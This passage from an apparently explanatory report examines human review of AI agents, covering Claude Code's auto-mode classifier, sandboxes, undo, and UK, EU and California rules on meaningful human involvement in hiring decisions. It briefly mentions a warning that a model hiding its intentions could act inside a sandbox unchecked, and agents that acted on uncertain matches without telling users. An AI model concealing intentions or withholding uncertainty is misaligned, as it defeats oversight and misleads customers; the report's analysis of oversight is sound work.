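Users also need to know which of their instructions an automated reviewer will enforce. If a user tells Claude Code "wait until I review before deploying", its classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the restriction can be lost if compaction removes the message. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule when the user needs a firm guarantee. Permission has to be more specific, so a user who says "you can force-push" must also name the branch before the agent can overwrite a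 project's history.

Some people who use auto mode still review certain actions themselves. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes three examples:

- An engineer at the robotics company Nuro reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out.
- An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action on live infrastructure.
- A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

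Anthropic published these accounts to promote the feature, so they aren't evidence that it is safe. But the exceptions closely match AWS's higher tiers, and all three involve either people outside the task or systems where mistakes have serious consequences.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's study of flagged sessions is the only comparison of harm in real work. It found serious unrequested harm at rates of 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. A model scored harm from 0 (easy to reverse and limited to the user's own computer) to 10 (permanent damage to a whole company), and the percentages count scores of 7 or more. Anthropic found a gap between the two modes at every level it tested.

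A gap between the modes could arise because users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random, or because of how Anthropic's safety systems selected the sessions. Suppose each mode had 63 harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they also flagged attempts that auto mode had blocked. Then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would be harmful, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions.

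Anthropic doesn't explain what causes a flag, so this is only a possibility. A better study would randomly assign willing users to a mode and count the harm in all their sessions. Until then, the flagged sessions are weak evidence that auto mode is safer, though they give no reason to think it's more dangerous than manual approval as people actually practise it.

### Plans, batches, sandboxes and undo

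Automated review is one way to save a person's time. There are four other common methods, and each leaves a different gap:

| Method | What it does well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan review | Catches a misunderstood task before the agent does any work | Wrong details in later actions |
| Batching | Lets the reviewer compare similar cases | Facts that change during the wait |
| Sandbox | Limits what any mistake can reach | Damage inside the sandbox |
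| Undo | Repairs harm that nobody predicted | Anything that has already affected outsiders |

**Plan review** is a good use of a reviewer's attention because one decision can affect an entire run. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project but normally can't edit it until the user approves a plan. The user can edit the plan or send it back. Users reject plans much more often than individual actions. Zhou and colleagues' study suggests that early corrections save the most time.

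When a user approves a plan, Anthropic offers one option that starts the work in auto mode and another that asks the user to approve each edit. Someone who agrees with the plan may not notice that the first option also hands over the approval of later actions.

**Batching** means collecting requests and reviewing them together. This may help a reviewer notice something suspicious, such as four refunds to the same new bank account, that would look ordinary if each request were reviewed alone. But batching doesn't reduce the work much unless comparing requests makes decisions faster, and the wait makes stale approvals more likely. An "approve all" button would also make it easy to skip the review.

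Reviewing work in batches is safer when nobody has used the work yet. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits files freely and the user reviews all the changes afterwards. That mode also lets the agent delete files in the working folder without asking, so the user needs a backup.

**Sandboxes** can remove the need for most reviews, as in OpenAI's example, where 9,280 actions went unreviewed. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a user's own computer has no network access by default and can change files only in the active workspace. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's internet policy for its own agents, which allows expected sites, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

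If routine work causes too many approval requests, OpenAI advises changing the sandbox before loosening the review. For example, the user can give the agent access to one more folder or allow a specific test command. Allowing every command that starts with `python` would be too broad, since a Python program can do almost anything.

Sandboxes take effort to maintain, and they don't protect what is inside them, so an agent that can edit a project can also ruin it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

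**Undo** helps when neither a person nor an automated reviewer can predict what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* tested YoloFS, the file system that holds back an agent's changes, without any reviewer. The agent reversed some of its own changes in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and 3 of those 66 ended in harm. Of the 36 runs in which it reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm. The agents chose when to use undo, so the comparison can't show how much harm undo prevented, but it suggests that undo helps little when the agent doesn't notice a problem.

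Being able to undo an action can also make agents less careful. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues told 13 earlier agents that they could reverse a cancellation, those that had held back before became more willing to act. Of the 12 agents that acted after the search gave a total of two matches, 11 told the user about the uncertainty in at most half of those runs. An undo button is of little use to a customer who doesn't know that the agent may have cancelled the wrong flight. The software should show the customer which record it changed and how long they have to reverse the change.

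### How to spend an hour of review

Suppose the ten agents with 120 requests an hour all work for the shop. Of these requests, 84 are only to read data or save a draft. Another 30 are for small refunds to the card used for the purchase, and the other six are for large refunds, refunds to new accounts or unusual cases.

The shop can let the 84 run inside a sandbox. Software can approve the 30 small refunds if they meet fixed conditions and stay within a daily total. The remaining six requests go to the clerk, who can spend five minutes on each instead of 35 seconds, for a total of 30 minutes.

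The clerk should spend another 15 minutes of each hour checking three of the small refunds, chosen at random, which comes to 24 checks in an eight-hour shift. If 2% of small refunds are wrong, the clerk has a 38% chance of sampling at least one wrong refund in one shift and a 91% chance over five shifts. The remaining 15 minutes of each hour leave room for breaks and busy periods.

If the clerk misses too many planted faults, the shop should improve the requests or the training before it sends more cases. If the random checks turn up too many wrong refunds, it should lower the limit for automatic approval, which requires more review time or fewer agents.

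## When does the law treat a human review as real?

The shop can use random checks to estimate how many small refunds are wrong, but nobody reviews the refunds outside the sample. For a $20 refund, that has few legal consequences. If the agents were sorting job applications in the same way, the employer could be making *solely automated* decisions, even with a person working in the pipeline every day.

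In UK and EU data protection law, a decision is solely automated when no human has a meaningful part in it. If the decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as refusing them a loan or a job, the organisation generally has to tell them about the decision, explain it, and let them challenge it and ask for a human to intervene. A token approval doesn't remove these duties, so an employer that mistakes its approval gate for a real review may have to give rejected applicants explanations and appeals that it has never set up.

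### UK law since February 2026

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) used to prohibit solely automated decisions with significant effects, unless a contract made them necessary, the law authorised them or the person explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this rule, Article 22, with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains in the *Introduction* to its recruitment report that organisations can now make such decisions on almost any legal basis for using personal data, as long as they apply safeguards. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, must meet further conditions.

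The new articles also define a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO calls this a clarification in *Meaningful human involvement*, another chapter of the recruitment report, since its earlier guidance already ruled out rubber-stamping.

On 31 March 2026, the ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), its draft guidance on the new articles. It covers four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to comment on it, human intervention, and a way to contest the outcome. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that a general privacy notice won't provide enough information. The organisation has to explain the actual outcome and which aspects of the person's case influenced it.

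The ICO's draft guidance was still not final in mid-November, so its criteria for a human review could change. The *ADM Guidance Consultation* (2026) closed on 29 May, and the ICO's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in development, gave "Winter 2026" as the due date for the final version. On 13 November, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still called the guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming".

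### What the ICO expects of a reviewer

The criteria are in a chapter of the draft called *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where "ADM" stands for automated decision-making. The right-hand column applies them to a recruiter:

| What the reviewer should do or have | What this could mean in hiring |
|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | The recruiter looks at the application before the employer rejects it |
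| Be able to influence the outcome | The software can still move the applicant forward |
| Have discretion and authority to change the decision | The recruiter can overrule a low score |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | The recruiter knows what the score measures and when it tends to be wrong |
| Take the relevant data and factors into account | The recruiter reads the application as well as the score |

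The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person, and the organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer took part. The ICO's list specifies when the review must happen and is close to the working definition of a substantive review, except that it sets no minimum time.

Several methods that save a reviewer's time would fail these criteria. The ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks because they leave some decisions with no human review. If a recruiter checks every twentieth rejection, the other nineteen applicants get no review. Checking rejections after the emails have gone out is too late, although it could help the employer offer an appeal. Designing the system doesn't count as review either, so approving an agent's plan or choosing the weights in a score wouldn't make the later decisions human ones. An automated reviewer can't meet the criteria because it isn't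 a person.

The rules cover fewer actions than most approval gates do. The ICO defines a decision as a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what happens to someone or engage their rights. Software makes a decision when it assesses a prospective tenant from their letting history and payment behaviour, but not when it rejects a type of payment card the business doesn't accept, because a person has already set that rule.

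The effect also has to be significant, and whether it is depends on the person's situation. A frozen bank account can qualify, while a film recommendation usually won't. If an organisation can't reliably tell which people a decision will seriously affect, the ICO wants it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

### What the ICO found in recruitment

For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO contacted 37 employers it thought were likely using automated recruitment tools. Most thought the rules on solely automated decisions were unlikely to apply to them. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably making such decisions, and all 16 agreed to act on its recommendations.

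Hiring managers typically reviewed candidates' scores on a dashboard and selected people for the next stage, so the employers regarded the software as decision support. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates, especially when many people had applied.

One of the ICO's case studies describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can read everyone's answers and was trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, although the manager had the authority, information and training to decide otherwise.

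In a contrasting example, a tool ranks candidates on their interview answers. A recruiter reviews every candidate's score and answers, can also consult their CVs, and decides who progresses. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. The difference is how the recruiter treats the candidates the tool ranked low, so two employers using the same software could have different legal duties.

In *Key findings*, the ICO reports that employers who mistakenly thought human involvement meant their decisions weren't automated hadn't put in place the legal safeguards for candidates' rights. Most of the privacy notices it reviewed were too general to tell candidates how the employer was using their data. Many employers did have ordinary procedures for challenging a hiring decision, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on.

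These findings don't show how common the problem is across the UK. The ICO chose employers that seemed likely to use automation and relied on what they volunteered rather than auditing them. It also didn't study what happened to candidates, so it doesn't know how many good applicants the tools rejected. It cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc in which 37% of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

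The findings cast doubt on surveys that rely on organisations' own descriptions. In its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO cites a 2024 government survey in which only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making. The ICO suggests the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement and organisations label them "decision support". But the employers in the recruitment study also used that label, and the ICO thought it was probably wrong for 16 of them.

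### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment in the EU

The EU has kept the rule that the UK replaced, Article 22 of the GDPR. As Rijo (2026) sets out in *Explaining automated decision-making*, the article restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Even when an organisation relies on a contract or consent, people can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In 2017 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". They also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains.

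A company can't avoid Article 22 by pointing to whoever built the software. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) notes that Uber had built its own system and still owed people meaningful human involvement. An employer that buys a ranking agent should likewise remain responsible for how it decides about applicants. Rijo links automated decisions under Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber.

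The company that produces a score can have duties of its own. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. Although SCHUFA didn't decide who got a loan, the court held that its score could be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

The judgment matters for agentic pipelines because it means that what the law counts as the decision can come before the final approval. Suppose a ranking agent scores an applicant 31 out of 100 and the recruiter invites only people who score above 80. The recruiter controls the invitations, but the score has already determined the outcome for this applicant. The court left the meaning of "strongly" to individual cases. A recruiter who reads the whole application and often departs from the score is in a much better legal position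 than one who never looks at applicants below the cut-off.

In another judgment, from February 2025, the court held that people are entitled to learn the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied to them. A company that considers these a trade secret must put that claim to an authority or court instead of refusing to answer. An employer therefore needs a record of how its agents reached each result, and should make sure its supplier will provide one.

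### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, regulates the system rather than the individual decision. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The provider has to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

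- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene in the system or stop it safely

The employer has duties too. Under Article 26, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

An employer's decision could fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR if a recruiter properly considers each applicant. The ranking tool would still be covered by Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems even when a person makes every final decision. Conversely, a system with an excellent override button could satisfy Article 14, but if the employer's recruiters never use the button, the resulting rejections could still be solely automated under the GDPR.

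Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Employers can find the current date in the latest amended text of the Act. The GDPR's rules apply in the meantime.

### California's definition

California's regulations themselves define human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision, review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If a business uses the output for a significant decision without such a reviewer, its software counts as "automated decisionmaking technology". People then have rights to notice and information and, with some exceptions, can opt out. Rijo says these duties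 begin on 1 January 2027.

This definition is already final, unlike the ICO's criteria, and is easier to turn into a checklist. It also requires analysis, so a recruiter who has authority but never uses it wouldn't qualify. But it doesn't specify when the review must happen, whereas the ICO requires it before the decision affects anyone.

### A hiring pipeline with two agents

Suppose 1,000 people apply for an employer's graduate scheme. The application form asks whether they have the right to work in the country, and software rejects those who answer no. A screening agent then reads the remaining CVs and rejects people who seem to lack relevant experience. A ranking agent scores the rest and shortlists the top 40. A recruiter reads those 40 applications, removes ten and approves the others for interview.

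The numbers are invented, but the ICO's draft gives a fairly clear answer for each group:

| What led to the rejection | Applicants rejected | What the recruiter saw of them | Likely position under the ICO's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "no" to the right-to-work question | 100 | Nothing | No decision in the legal sense, because the software applied a fixed rule |
| The screening agent's view of their experience | 500 | Nothing | Solely automated |
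| A score too low for the shortlist | 360 | Nothing, or a name and score | Solely automated |
| The recruiter's own reading | 10 | The whole application | Human decision, if the recruiter meets the other criteria |

The recruiter carefully reviewed the 40 applications, but the agents had already made the decisions about 860 other people. For someone the screening agent rejected, the decision came when the agent judged their experience. For the person ranked 41st, it came when the ranking agent gave them a score below the cut-off.

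Approving the shortlist may not count as a real review of the other 860 people, because the recruiter didn't assess them. The employer might argue that no one was rejected until the recruiter approved the list. If the software held back every rejection email until then and let the recruiter open any file, the recruiter had the authority and the chance to act in time. But the ICO's red, amber and green example suggests that an unused power to intervene isn't enough. The request "Approve this shortlist of 40?" also doesn't mention the larger effect of approval, which is to reject everyone else.

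An agent described as a filter may still be judging candidates. A right-to-work check applies a yes-or-no rule that someone wrote in advance, but checking for "relevant experience" requires an evaluation of each CV, even if the agent returns only yes or no. An employer could make that choice itself by setting a fixed requirement instead, such as a particular licence, though a crude rule could exclude good candidates.

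In the UK, the employer can either keep the automated rejections and apply the safeguards, or have a person properly consider every applicant at every stage. If the recruiter spent five minutes on each of the 860 applicants, the work would take about 72 hours. At 35 seconds each, it would take a little over eight hours, but the recruiter might have time to read little more than the score.

The safeguards could take less work. If 5% of the 860 asked for a human review and each review took 20 minutes, the employer would need about 14 hours, plus time to prepare explanations. But the other 817 people would get no human consideration, and some with good grounds for complaint might not realise it. A recruiter who handles the appeals would need authority to add people to the interview list, and the list would need to have places left.

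An employer in the EU that chooses the safeguards must also qualify for one of Article 22's exceptions, which may be difficult. The ICO considers consent and contract unlikely to be suitable grounds for using personal data in most recruitment, and EU employers could face the same objections. Under California's definition, the recruiter's work would probably count as human involvement for the 40 people on the shortlist but not for the 860 whose applications nobody analysed.

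### Decisions that build up over many steps

This pipeline has only a few fixed stages. An agent that chooses its own steps could search for information about an applicant, infer that they are likely to leave soon, and pass that guess to another agent as a fact. The recruiter might then receive a neat summary that doesn't show which step produced the guess.

The ICO discussed such problems in a report on agentic AI in January 2026. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, it warned that the many actions and decisions agents take to reach a goal could reduce the opportunity for meaningful human intervention. False information can also spread through the stages of a decision. In the ICO's example, an agent assesses a possible tenant using incorrect data, and the original error may be hard to find and correct. The ICO is clear that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with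 personal data, but it is unsure whether they will be able to monitor a growing number of agents. They might need other agents to help.

The report contains early ideas, and the ICO's *Next steps* warns readers not to treat it as guidance. In October 2026, the ICO asked for evidence on how organisations handle these problems in practice. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30 requests for evidence, including one on how logging can support lawful decisions that have several stages.

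For now, the employer could record the step that ended each application, the rule or score behind it, and what the recruiter opened before approving the result, though opening a file wouldn't prove that the recruiter reviewed it properly.

### What the rules don't specify

None of these rules sets a minimum review time. This is partly reasonable, because one application may need ten seconds and another ten minutes, but it makes a quick review and a token one hard to tell apart. In a discussion the ICO held with trade unions, law firms, industry and others, participants said that a key challenge was showing that human involvement is more than token.

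The rules also set no minimum for how many bad decisions a reviewer has to catch. A recruiter could have training, authority and the full file, and still miss most of the applicants an agent had wrongly rejected. Tests with planted faults make this a realistic concern. Like approval rates, the rate at which the recruiter overrules the agent wouldn't show how many wrong rejections were missed.

An employer could plant strong applications from invented people, give them low scores and count how many the recruiter advances anyway. If the recruiter advanced none of them, that would be a strong sign that the recruiter was just following the scores. A good result wouldn't prove that the review was lawful.

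The organisation also largely decides what form the approval request takes. The ICO expects the reviewer to consider the relevant data, and Article 14 requires an interface that supports oversight, but neither prescribes a particular screen design. The employer could show the recruiter a large red label first, or hide the score until the recruiter has read the answers and recorded a view.
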